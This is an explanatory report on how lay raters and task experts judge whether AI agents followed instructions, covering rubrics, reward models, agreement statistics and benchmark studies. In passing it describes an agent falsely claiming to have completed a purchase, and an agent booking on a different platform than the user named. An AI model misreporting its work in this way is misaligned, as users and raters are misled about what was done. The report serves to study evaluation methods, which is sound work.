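# Do lay raters and task experts agree on whether an agent followed instructions?

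## What is judged, and who counts as an expert

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge whether a system did what its user asked. These raters may read a chatbot's answer, go through the steps of a program that operates a web browser, or watch a video of a robot arm. Developers use their verdicts to compare systems and to train new ones. Some raters are ordinary internet users earning a little money, while others have years of professional training, and the two groups may not agree about the same piece of work.

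*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on which users may differ. A user asks an agent (a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) to book a restaurant table on resy.com, and it books the right restaurant at the right hour, but on opentable.com. One rater might call this a success because the user wanted dinner and now has a table. Another might call it a failure because the user named a website, perhaps to spend a credit there. Careful raters can disagree here because they differ on which words of the instruction set the goal and which only suggested a way to reach it.

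Rosset and colleagues settled such cases by having annotators ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Annotators assume that this user cares about the primary intent (the table) and is flexible about the platform unless the instruction says otherwise. Under the same rule, rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, but buying a warranty when the user wanted only the product is not. The rule is workable, though a strict reader could argue that a user who names a website has already said the platform matters, and a rater who has never seen the rule may well reach the opposite verdict.

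### Compliance, correctness, quality and taste

A *compliance judgment* is a rater's verdict on whether an agent did what its instruction asked. Raters easily confuse this with whether the output is correct, whether it is good, or whether they like it. Suppose the instruction asks for a three-sentence summary of a tax rule. A five-sentence summary breaks the instruction even if every sentence is accurate. A clumsy summary still complies if it has three sentences. A rater who enjoys a chatty tone may prefer a version that breaks the instruction and gets the rule wrong.

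Correctness is the hardest of these to separate from instruction-following, since many instructions include it. Someone who asks for a drug's side effects, for example, wants an accurate list. Researchers draw the line in different places. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of 500 instructions for language models, looks mainly at the explicit intentions in each instruction and leaves out truthfulness. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) includes a scoring guide for an *LLM judge*, a language model that stands in for a human rater. The guide defines instruction-following as adherence to the requested content, constraints and format, and it covers implicit instructions as well as explicit ones. If a user asks for a three-sentence tax summary, a false one of the right length could pass under the narrower definition. Under the wider one,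 the result depends on whether "be accurate" counts as an implicit instruction, which most guides largely leave to the rater's judgment.

How much a specialist's knowledge can matter also depends on whether raters are asked to treat correctness as part of compliance. Anyone can check that an answer has three sentences, but few people can check whether it states a tax rule correctly. If correctness counts, some of any gap between lay raters and specialists on a tax task will come from differences in what they know about tax rather than in how they understand the instruction.

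Many datasets combine compliance with other qualities in a single rating. Qin and colleagues compared their own method with a conventional scale from 1 to 5, on which a 5 goes to a response that is accurate, detailed and in line with every requirement. A 3 goes to one that lacks critical details "or includes inaccuracies", so it could record either a missed requirement or a wrong fact. The chatbot dataset MultiPref, discussed later in this report, collects separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It has no separate category for compliance, although helpfulness will usually include much of it.

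Researchers can score instruction-following separately from other qualities without much difficulty. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten trained annotators scored responses to 50 prompts for task fidelity (0 or 1) and text quality (1 to 5). The scoring prompts in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) likewise use separate scales for instruction-following and honesty.

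### Four ways to record a verdict

The simplest format is *pass or fail*. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people a video of a robot arm and asked whether the robot had moved a plastic water bottle from the table into the trash, yes or no. This format gives a clear answer but doesn't allow partial credit, so a rater judging the OpenTable booking has to either pass it or fail it.

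A *numerical score* allows for partial success but is less clear. On the instruction-following scale of *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a response earns a 3 if it meets the goal but neglects the restrictions, or the reverse, or if it acknowledges both with "slight deviations". It earns a 4 for "minor deviations". Two attentive raters could see the same flaw and disagree about whether it was slight or minor. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that finer rating scales produce more variation than binary labels.

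A *list of criteria*, or *rubric*, splits an instruction into separate requirements. The rater marks each requirement, or *criterion*, as met or not met. Qin and colleagues turned the instruction "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews" into three yes-or-no questions: is the text a questionnaire, is it for hotel guests, and would it help them write reviews? The first two are easy to answer. The third still has the original difficulty, as Qin and colleagues concede, because people define "helpful" differently.

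Rubrics are common in work on computer-using agents, where raters study a *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's actions on one task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI read trajectories alongside the screenshots and mark each rubric item pass or fail. Studies differ in how they turn rubric results into a verdict of success. Annotators in *RealGUINoise* (2026), a test of agents on cluttered or disrupted screens, can label a run a success only if it satisfies every criterion. Rosset and colleagues gave points for each criterion and counted the agent's execution as successful if the median of the annotators' scores was at least 0.8. They judged separately whether the user's goal was reached. A run that earned 90% of the points would fail under the first rule and pass under the second, even if the annotators agreed about what the agent did.

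The remaining format is a *preference label*, where the rater sees two responses or behaviours and picks the better one. Suppose one agent books on OpenTable and another stops to report that Resy has no tables. A rater can choose between them without deciding whether either complied, and possibly neither did. Xu and Jurgens describe scores and pairwise choices as capturing related but distinct judgments. So lay raters and specialists may agree on which of two answers is better and still disagree on whether it followed the instruction.

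### From labels to a reward model

Preference labels matter so much because of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgments of its outputs. In the usual arrangement a language model writes two responses to an instruction, a rater picks one, and the choice joins a large dataset of others like it. Developers use the dataset to fit a *reward model*, a second model that reads a response and returns a single number predicting how well people would judge it. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, call this number a utility, and describe the Bradley–Terry model as the standard way to learn it from choices. If responses *a* and *b* have utilities *u(a)* and *u(b)*, the model puts the probability that a rater picks *a* at

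$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a) - u(b))}}$$

so that equal utilities give even odds, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting consists of adjusting the reward model until the choices that raters really made come out as probable as possible. Then the language model trains against the reward model, and whatever earns high numbers becomes more frequent. No rater is present at that stage. If the raters tended to favour the OpenTable booking, the reward model will tend to favour swaps of that sort, and the agent will learn to make them. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a two-way choice conveys the direction of a preference and not its strength, which means that a lay rater's shrug and a specialist's firm verdict can enter the data looking exactly alike.

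### Expert in what?

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compares the labels that different groups of raters gave to the same items, and writes that "every preference benchmark rests on a hiring decision." That decision is hard for outsiders to assess, because researchers use "expert" to mean at least three things.

One kind of expertise is *knowledge of the subject*, which lets a tax adviser tell whether a summary is right. MultiPref's experts have this kind, since each holds a graduate degree in the relevant field. Another is *training in the rating rules*. Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators and had them practise on ten trajectories with known answers before the real work. These annotators need no special knowledge of restaurants or shopping, but they know what counts as success under the rubric. A third is *knowledge of the system being judged*, which helps a rater notice, for example,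 that an agent announced a purchase it never completed. The four annotators of *RealGUINoise* belonged to the research team, and each had more than two years of experience in research on agents that operate websites and graphical interfaces.

One person can have all three, or any one without the others, and calling someone an "expert" doesn't specify which they have. Qin and colleagues used three specialists in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language) as their experts. These specialists judged responses to 50 instructions on a wide range of topics, with the help of online research. Rosset and colleagues call their in-house annotators experts. In the robot study by Violette and colleagues, the experimenters provided the reference answer. They knew what each video was meant to show because they had staged it by remote control.

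In this report, a *lay rater* is someone who judges without special training in the task's subject or in the system being judged, and a *task expert* is someone with relevant training. The definition of a task expert is deliberately loose because no tighter one would fit the published studies, and any account of a study's results has to include that study's own definition.

For everyday tasks, it is unclear whether expert raters need subject knowledge. The person who wanted dinner is the best judge of whether a restaurant booking is acceptable. Rosset and colleagues chose a lay standard, the verdict of a reasonable user, so their in-house experts were in effect predicting what a non-expert would accept. In medicine or law, the expert is more likely to be the better judge, because a user may be satisfied with a false answer.

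Only some of these works provide direct evidence about agreement between groups. Qin and colleagues gave the same responses to their NLP experts and to paid crowdworkers, Jha analysed items that both crowdworkers and screened experts had labelled, and Violette and colleagues could compare their participants' answers with their own. Rosset and colleagues' two groups of annotators worked on different trajectories from different sets of tasks, so a difference between their labels might come from either the tasks or the people.

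### How often papers say who judged

Because definitions vary this much, readers depend on authors to describe their raters. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how often authors do so. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published at six major NLP venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". A language model then found 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers and extracted the details of each. On 41 other papers coded by hand, the model matched the agreed human coding about as well as the human coders had matched one another.

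Papers turn out to be fairly open about where raters came from and much less so about how they were prepared:

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' level of expertise | 86.5% |
| Usable annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' proficiency in the language | 24.0% |
| Training given to raters | 18.7% |

The figure for expertise overstates how often papers report it. It counts 1,061 tasks, about 40% of the total, as "reported" because the coding scheme classed them as needing no specialised knowledge, even though nobody described the raters' expertise. Of the other 1,606 tasks, where expertise could have mattered, the papers gave a level for 1,245, or 78%. The figure for training may be too low, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted silence as a "no", and some of the missing 81% may have trained their raters without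 mentioning it. None of the scheme's 26 categories records whether raters knew the system they were judging. The closest information it records is whether a paper's authors did the annotation themselves, which was true of 6.7% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 10.5% in 2022–2025.

Over the same years, crowdsourcing fell from 47% of tasks in the earlier period to 25% in the later one, while tasks with highly expert raters rose from 19% to 37%. Studies that use people to evaluate a model's output, the use closest to judging whether an agent followed instructions, report less about their raters than studies that build datasets. The keyword search used to find these papers favours those that emphasise human annotation, so the true rates across the field may be lower.

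When two of the survey's coders independently read the same description of a group of raters, they chose the same level of expertise only 52.1% of the time. They disagreed this often even though the coders were academics, from master's students to professors, and worked from written definitions. "High" meant specialised knowledge relevant to the task, and "medium" meant some relevant background, such as that of students in a related field.

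## How to measure agreement between two groups of raters

The 52.1% on which the survey's two coders chose the same level of expertise is a *raw agreement*: the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is the easiest agreement figure to compute, but it can look high even when two groups differ a lot on the cases that matter. Take an invented example in which lay raters and task experts each return one verdict on the same 100 trajectories:

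| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters pass | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Lay raters fail | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (78 + 8)/100, or 86%. Much of that would arise even if nobody looked at the runs. Lay raters pass 90% and experts pass 80%, so if both handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of runs and both fail 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. That makes 74% agreement by luck. *Cohen's kappa* rescales the raw figure so that luck counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

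$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.46$$

The two groups therefore reach a little less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, this is "moderate" agreement. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue against such fixed scales, partly because kappa depends on how common each label is. If both groups had passed half of the runs, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Unequal pass rates also limit kappa. Groups that pass 90 and 80 runs must disagree on at least 10, so kappa can't exceed 0.62 here.

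Lay raters are more lenient than experts. They accept 12 of the 20 runs that experts fail, while experts accept 2 of the 10 that lay raters fail. Neither the 86% agreement nor the Cohen's kappa of 0.46 shows this difference. A developer who relies on lay raters to catch failures should care most about the 12 out of 20. It is worth publishing all four cells of the table because readers can calculate every other statistic from them.

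### More raters and finer scales

Researchers often use *Fleiss' kappa* to measure agreement when several people label each item. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for chance using label frequencies pooled across all raters. This suits a single panel whose members are interchangeable. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for checking whether software that detects seizures in newborns could replace a human expert on a panel without changing the panel's agreement.

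*Krippendorff's alpha* follows similar logic but starts from disagreement. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) present *GRASP*, a method for comparing groups of raters. They favour alpha for measuring agreement within a group because it can handle any number of raters, items and answer options. Alpha also allows for missing labels, which are common when each crowdworker judges only a few items.

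Both statistics treat all raters as if they came from one pool. Wong and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa for comparing two populations because it lets each have its own pass rate. The choice hardly matters in the 100-trajectory example, where pooling gives a pass rate of 85%, chance agreement of 74.5% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45. For groups with several raters each, Wong and colleagues extend Cohen's formula to a *cross-kappa*, which compares every label from one group with every label from the other and ignores pairs within a group.

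Numerical scores need something else, since a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* handles this by giving larger gaps larger penalties, usually the square of the distance. The *intraclass correlation* instead measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

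If one rater is generally harsher than another, this version counts that as disagreement. Other versions leave out the middle term of the denominator and measure only whether raters put the items in a similar order, so researchers should state which version they used.

### Agreement within each group

Lay raters and experts can have a low kappa even if they hold the same standards, because careless raters often disagree with everyone, including each other. Suppose both groups apply the same standard to yes-or-no items, half of which deserve a yes. Experts make errors on 10% of items and lay raters on 20%, and all errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so two experts agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, while an expert and a lay rater agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

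| Pair of raters | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 82% | 0.64 |
| One expert, one lay rater | 74% | 0.48 |
| Two lay raters | 68% | 0.36 |

A researcher who saw only the first two rows might conclude that lay raters understand the task differently, though by assumption they don't. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing the agreement between groups by the geometric mean of the agreement within each. Here that gives

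$$\frac{0.48}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36}} = 1$$

so noise accounts for the whole gap. They also suggest that a comparison of crowdworkers with experts could divide by the experts' agreement alone. In this example that would give 0.75 and wrongly suggest a difference in standards. The index that Prabhakaran and colleagues propose, agreement within a group divided by its agreement with outsiders, has a similar weakness. It would be 1.33 for the experts and 0.75 for the lay raters, and they read values above 1 as a sign that a group has a perspective of its own.

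Wong and colleagues tested their correction on labels for facial expressions in videos, collected separately in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For "awe", the cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but kappa within each city was only about 0.12. The corrected figure was 0.69, so most of the apparent disagreement between the cities came from raters applying the label inconsistently within each city. For "contentment", raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur each had a fairly stable idea of the label, but the two ideas had almost nothing in common. Kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, while the cross-kappa between them was about zero.

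A corrected figure well below 1 could mean that the two groups hold different standards or that many raters in one group made the same mistake. For example, if an agent falsely says it completed a purchase and most lay raters believe it, they will agree with each other and disagree with experts who checked, even though both groups want the same thing from the agent. The noise calculation excludes this case because it assumes that raters' errors are independent, which they often aren't.

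A study with a real expert shows why both within-group figures are needed. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers labelled anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments, and a domain expert then relabelled 120 of the comments. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, higher than the 0.47 among the crowdworkers. The noise example has the same pattern (0.48 against 0.36), so the expert may have applied the same standard as the crowdworkers but more consistently. Because the study had only one expert, it could not measure how well experts agree with one another.

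The same expert's kappa rose to 0.73 against the crowd's majority label. Voting cancels some individual errors. If three lay raters each err independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time, which would raise their agreement with an expert in the noise example from 74% to 82%. Agreement with a majority label therefore measures something different from agreement with individual raters, and the two can't be compared directly.

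For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three experts and a group of crowdworkers rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions about empathy. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. For noise alone to explain that drop, crowdworkers would have to agree with each other at a kappa of only about 0.19, by the formula above. That is possible for untrained raters on a subjective task. But the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and its agreement with them was barely related to how well the experts agreed among themselves (a correlation of 0.17). If vague questions were the main problem, the crowd should have agreed with the experts more on the questions where the experts agreed with each other.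 A difference in standards seems likely here, though standards can differ more on empathy than on most instructions.

### Groups that mix experts and novices

If two groups are equally consistent and hold the same standard, a mixed group should agree about as well as either group alone. Researchers often cite a meta-analysis as evidence that mixed groups agree less. For example, Gandhi and Strubell (2026) write in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* that the meta-analysis found comparable agreement among experts and among non-experts, but poorer agreement in mixed groups.

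Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of language annotation. Average agreement was 81% in groups of experts, 81% in groups of novices and 78% in mixed groups, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.66). Their summary nevertheless states that groups with one level of expertise "achieved generally higher agreement rates", which may be the source of the looser claim in later papers.

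The evidence is stronger for prosodic transcription, where annotators mark features of speech such as stress and intonation. Agreement averaged 87% among experts, 87% among novices, and 78% in mixed groups (p < 0.01). This task supplied 26 of the 27 mixed-group figures in the meta-analysis and had the highest average agreement of the three tasks. The overall comparison therefore compared mixed groups doing a relatively easy task with experts and novices doing all three, which may have hidden much of the difference. The true gap between experts and novices could also be wider than nine points, because a mixed group's average includes pairs of experts and pairs of novices.

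Still, Bayerl and Paul drew the three averages from largely different studies, which used different recordings, coding schemes and numbers of annotators. Their novices were mostly linguistics students, who know far more about the subject than typical crowdworkers. The transcription result fits the idea that experts and novices follow different conventions. Experts and novices in mixed groups labeled the same material, but the average for those groups doesn't show how often experts agreed with novices.

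### The swap test

Two groups of raters can appear to differ by chance, even when they judge the same items. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The researcher keeps every judgment unchanged but randomly reassigns the "lay" and "expert" tags among the people who judged each item, so an item with two lay raters and two experts still has two of each. The researcher then recomputes the disagreement between the groups across all items, and repeats the process several thousand times. If the real disagreement is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, chance is a poor explanation for it.

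The tags have to be shuffled within each item because some items are harder than others. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, explains why for a similar design with matched sets of cases. If the tags make no difference, every way of assigning them to the labels in a set is equally likely, so the shuffled results show exactly what chance would produce. Shuffling across the whole dataset would lose the link between labels in the same set.

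If both experts mark an item as a fail and both lay raters mark it as a pass, all four expert–lay pairs disagree. Two of the four raters can be labeled experts in six ways, and only two of those put the passes and fails in separate groups. In the other four, each group has one pass and one fail, and half of the expert–lay pairs disagree. One such item is weak evidence, because randomly assigned labels would separate the passes from the fails one time in three. The chance of ten independent items all splitting this way is about one in 59,000.

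*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses within-item shuffling to test whether individual annotators have lasting habits in how they explain their labels. In one dataset, annotator identity explained an average of 3.9% of the variation in features of the explanations. The average was 0.6% across 5,000 shuffles, so the habits had a small effect but were very unlikely to be due to chance.

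The test works only if swapping the tags can change its statistic. With one lay verdict and one expert verdict on each of the 100 trajectories, the number of disagreements is 14 however the tags are swapped. *AgentFairBench* warns of the same problem with a statistic based on the highest and lowest scores in each set. Shuffling can't alter it, so the test finds no difference even if one exists. Swapping the tags does change which group was more lenient, though, and lay raters were more lenient in 12 of the 14 disagreements. If each group were equally likely to be the more lenient one in each disagreement, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 1.3% of the time.

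Lay raters' extra errors can't explain that imbalance if they are as likely to fail a run that deserves a pass as to pass one that deserves a fail. When most runs deserve a pass, extra errors turn more passes into fails than fails into passes. If experts with a 10% error rate passed 80 runs, lay raters with a 20% error rate would pass about 73, but in the example they passed 90. Something must be making the lay raters lenient, though the test can't identify it.

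The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the disagreements are independent. If one generous lay rater supplied all 12, they are weak evidence about lay raters in general. Prabhakaran and colleagues deal with this by shuffling the group tags between raters, so that all of one person's labels move together. They used the method on safety ratings that 104 people gave to the same 350 chatbot conversations. The method needs a good number of raters, because three lay raters and three experts can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even the most extreme result would then have a 5% chance of being luck, however many items they judge.

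### When the expert majority becomes the truth

Many studies skip these comparisons, treat the experts' majority verdict as correct and report the lay raters' "accuracy" against it. In the 100-trajectory example, lay raters would score 86% and the expert panel 100%, but the panel's score is uninformative because its verdict is compared with itself. Treating the lay verdict as correct would reverse the two scores on the same data.

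Individual experts also gain an advantage when they are scored against a majority that includes their own vote. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*, and according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it inflates estimates of accuracy. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect. Six lung ultrasound specialists and users of a phone app that offers prizes for accurate labels classified the same 198 clips. Against the majority of all six specialists, the average specialist scored 85.0% and the crowd's combined label scored 87.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers scored each specialist against only the other five, the specialists' average fell to 80.8%, the crowd's was 87.4%, and the crowd's lead became statistically significant.

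That result does not show that an ordinary person reads ultrasound better than a specialist, because the crowd's opinions were combined by vote while the specialists were scored one at a time. The app also gave its users feedback based on specialists' labels and discarded opinions from anyone whose recent score was below 80%. Of the users who remained, 53% had medical experience.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the same leave-one-out approach to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest. A researcher could put a lay rater in the model's place and compare them with each omitted expert.

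Leaving one expert out often creates ties, and the rule for breaking them affects the result. Duggan and colleagues broke ties at random. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, each of three readers was scored against the other two, and cases on which those two disagreed were dropped. Applied to the noise example, where experts are right 90% of the time and lay raters 80%, the rules give these scores:

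| What counts as the correct answer | Expert's score | Lay rater's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three experts, including the one being scored | 91% | 78% | 13 points |
| Verdict of two other experts, dropping ties | 89% | 79% | 10 points |
| Verdict of two other experts, breaking ties at random | 82% | 74% | 8 points |

Dropping ties comes closest to the true gap of 10 points here, but only because every item in the example is equally hard. In real data, the dropped items tend to be the difficult ones, where lay raters and experts may differ most. Kljajic and colleagues describe another option, in which raters discuss their disagreements until they agree on one label, but note that a few panel members can dominate the result. The choice of rule can matter even more with preference labels. Jha found that in MultiPref it changes the share of *winner reversals*, where the two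 groups name opposite winners, from 2.5% to 29.8%.

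## Judging instructions one requirement at a time

A rater who gives a response a single overall score has to decide which requirements it met and how much each one matters. Two raters can agree on which requirements were met and still give different scores. With a rubric, the rater only marks each criterion, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

The hotel questionnaire mentioned earlier comes from the easy half of InFoBench, the benchmark by Qin and colleagues. An instruction from the hard half calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and then a two-sentence summary. Qin and colleagues break it into eight questions:

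1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the main points and the overall sentiment?

The marking is strict, so if even one review out of ten is two sentences long, the answer to question 3 is no. A subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked that the questions were clear and couldn't sensibly be split further, though question 2 arguably covers two requirements.

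The resulting score is the *Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio* (DRFR), the share of all criteria that a model's responses meet. If instruction $i$ has $m_i$ criteria, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Suppose a model meets all three criteria for the questionnaire and six of the eight for the reviews. Its ratio is 9/11, or 82%. Averaging its scores on the two instructions would give 87.5%. The ratio is lower because it gives more weight to the instruction with more criteria. Within an instruction, every criterion counts the same, so a summary of the wrong length lowers the ratio as much as one with the wrong content.

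### A crowd against three experts

Qin and colleagues compared crowdworkers with NLP experts on responses to 50 instructions, half easy and half hard. The responses came from five models of 2023, ranging from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the human verdicts are still useful. Three experts answered yes-or-no questions about all 250 responses. For each instruction, three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, answered the same questions about its five responses. The workers needed at least 500 approved jobs and an approval rate above 90%, but no particular knowledge. GPT-4 also served as an LLM judge. The experts' majority vote counted as the correct answer.

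| | Experts | Crowd majority | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,416 | $187.50 | $19.40 |
| Time | 24 hours | 36 hours | 1 hour |
| Matched experts on easy criteria | reference | 90% | 93% |
| Matched experts on hard criteria | reference | 81% | 87% |
| Matched experts on all criteria | reference | 84% | 89% |
| Ordered two models as experts did | reference | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Named the opposite winner | reference | 13.7% | 3.0% |

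The crowd cost less than a seventh of the estimated cost of the experts, which is based on a typical salary of $59 an hour. The crowd's judgments on single criteria look fairly good for that price.

The drop from 90% to 81% on hard instructions is a little surprising, because many of the hard criteria are number and format requirements, such as sentence counts, that take no special expertise to check. Across the whole benchmark, these requirements make up 48% of the labels that Qin and colleagues attached to hard criteria and only 22% of those on easy ones. The workers may have had too much to do. They earned $1 per task either way, but judging five responses means answering about 14 questions for an average easy instruction and 31 for a hard one. GPT-4's score fell too, by six points, so some of the hard criteria were probably difficult for any judge.

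The 84% may also overstate how well the crowd workers did. Workers could answer "unknown" when they lacked the knowledge to judge a criterion, and Qin and colleagues left those answers out of the evaluation. The comparison may therefore have given less weight to some of the criteria on which lay raters most needed an expert.

Agreement was much lower when the verdicts were used to rank two models. On each instruction, the model whose response met a larger share of the criteria won, and equal shares counted as a tie. The crowd and the experts reached the same result in only 51.6% of comparisons. In another 34.7%, one group had a tie where the other had a winner, and in the remaining 13.7% they picked opposite winners.

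Errors on individual criteria compound when two responses are compared. Comparing them on three criteria takes six answers, and if each answer independently matches the experts' 90% of the time, all six match only 53% of the time. With six criteria and a match rate of 81%, all twelve match just 8% of the time. The crowd still ordered 51.4% of pairs correctly on hard instructions, because many errors cancel out or are too few to change the order. GPT-4's match rate on individual criteria was only five percentage points higher than the crowd's, yet it reversed far fewer pairs, possibly because a language model tends to repeat the same mistake on every response, which leaves their order unchanged, while a hurried worker's mistakes vary from one response to the next.

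### What criteria changed for the experts

The same three experts had given every response an overall score from 1 to 5 before they used the criteria. Qin and colleagues converted both kinds of score into comparisons between models and measured agreement among the experts with Fleiss' kappa. Kappa rose from 0.284 with overall scores to 0.532 with criteria. The gain was larger on easy instructions (0.241 to 0.537) than on hard ones (0.302 to 0.493).

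Qin and colleagues always had the experts give the overall score first, to keep the criteria from influencing it. The experts had therefore already read each response when they reached the criteria, and a second reading might have raised agreement. The kappa also measures agreement about which model did better, rather than about the yes-or-no answers themselves. On 30% to 40% of the yes-or-no questions, one expert disagreed with the other two on at least two of the five responses. Qin and colleagues cite wording that can lead to such disagreement, such as a letter of "around" 250 words or an "appealing" title.

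The improvement is weak evidence about lay raters because crowdworkers used only the criteria and never gave overall scores. It is therefore unknown how far they would have been from the experts without criteria. The criteria may have brought the two groups closer together, or they may have helped the experts agree with each other while leaving the crowdworkers as far from them as before. A proper test would have both groups use both methods in random order, but Qin and colleagues collected only three of the four combinations of group and method.

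The closest evidence on lay raters working without criteria comes from a different dataset. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 workers from the recruitment site Prolific to choose the better of two responses or call a tie. The workers had university degrees and had passed a screening test, but the researchers did not select them for subject knowledge. Four workers labeled each of 1,752 pairs. A worker's choice matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random choice.

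Lay raters agreed with each other less often on open questions (59.5%) and brainstorming (62.6%) than on extracting information from a text (73.8%) and reasoning over numerical data (74.3%). They agree more when there is something definite to check, which a good criterion provides. However, these figures measure preferences between whole responses, and no expert group judged the same pairs.

### Who checks the criteria now

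Language models now do much of the checking, while people write the criteria or label a sample to test the models' judgments. Four benchmarks from 2026 divide this work differently. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLM judges assess chatbots on 842 instructions. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) provides 75 dense, mostly work-related requests with 10 to 40 criteria each. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate phone apps, and *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that research a question and write a report.

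| Benchmark by | Who wrote the criteria | Who judged them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Language models and earlier benchmarks, with human revision | 22 trained college students | Kappa 0.67 between students |
| Mehta and colleagues | Domain experts | An LLM judge | No figure for human raters |
| Jang and colleagues | A language model, with human correction | An LLM judge and four annotators | Kappa 0.69 between judge and annotators |
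| Huang and colleagues | A language model working from Wikipedia | An LLM judge, tested on human-reviewed labels | Macro-F1 0.893 |

Macro-F1 averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, counting both misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. None of these figures compares lay raters with task experts.

Wen and colleagues call their students "human experts". The students had passed an exam and completed a tutorial, so they were trained in the rating rules. Subject knowledge hardly came into it, because the researchers had removed instructions that demanded highly specialised knowledge, along with ambiguous ones. Even after this filtering, two students judging independently reached a kappa of only 0.67. Since about 75% of the criteria were met, that corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 87%, not far above the 84% between InFoBench's crowd and its experts. (The InFoBench figure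 compares two majority votes, which should make agreement easier.)

The kappa rose to 0.87 in a later round of cross-checking, after an inspector had reviewed discrepancies and discussed them with the students. Wen and colleagues also kept a comparison between two responses only if both checkers approved it, which left 71.2% of the comparisons. The final labels are therefore cleaner than the judgments a developer would get from a single pass over ordinary data.

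Their method also avoids InFoBench's difficulty with ordering. One response counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If one response breaks the word limit and another gets the tone wrong, the benchmark doesn't rank them, so nobody has to decide which fault is worse. On the remaining pairs, human rankings correlated at 0.755 with the final labels, compared with 0.609 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 22 judges tested. People were better at recognising met criteria (an F1 score of 0.923) than violations (0.744), though violations are rarer and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer label.

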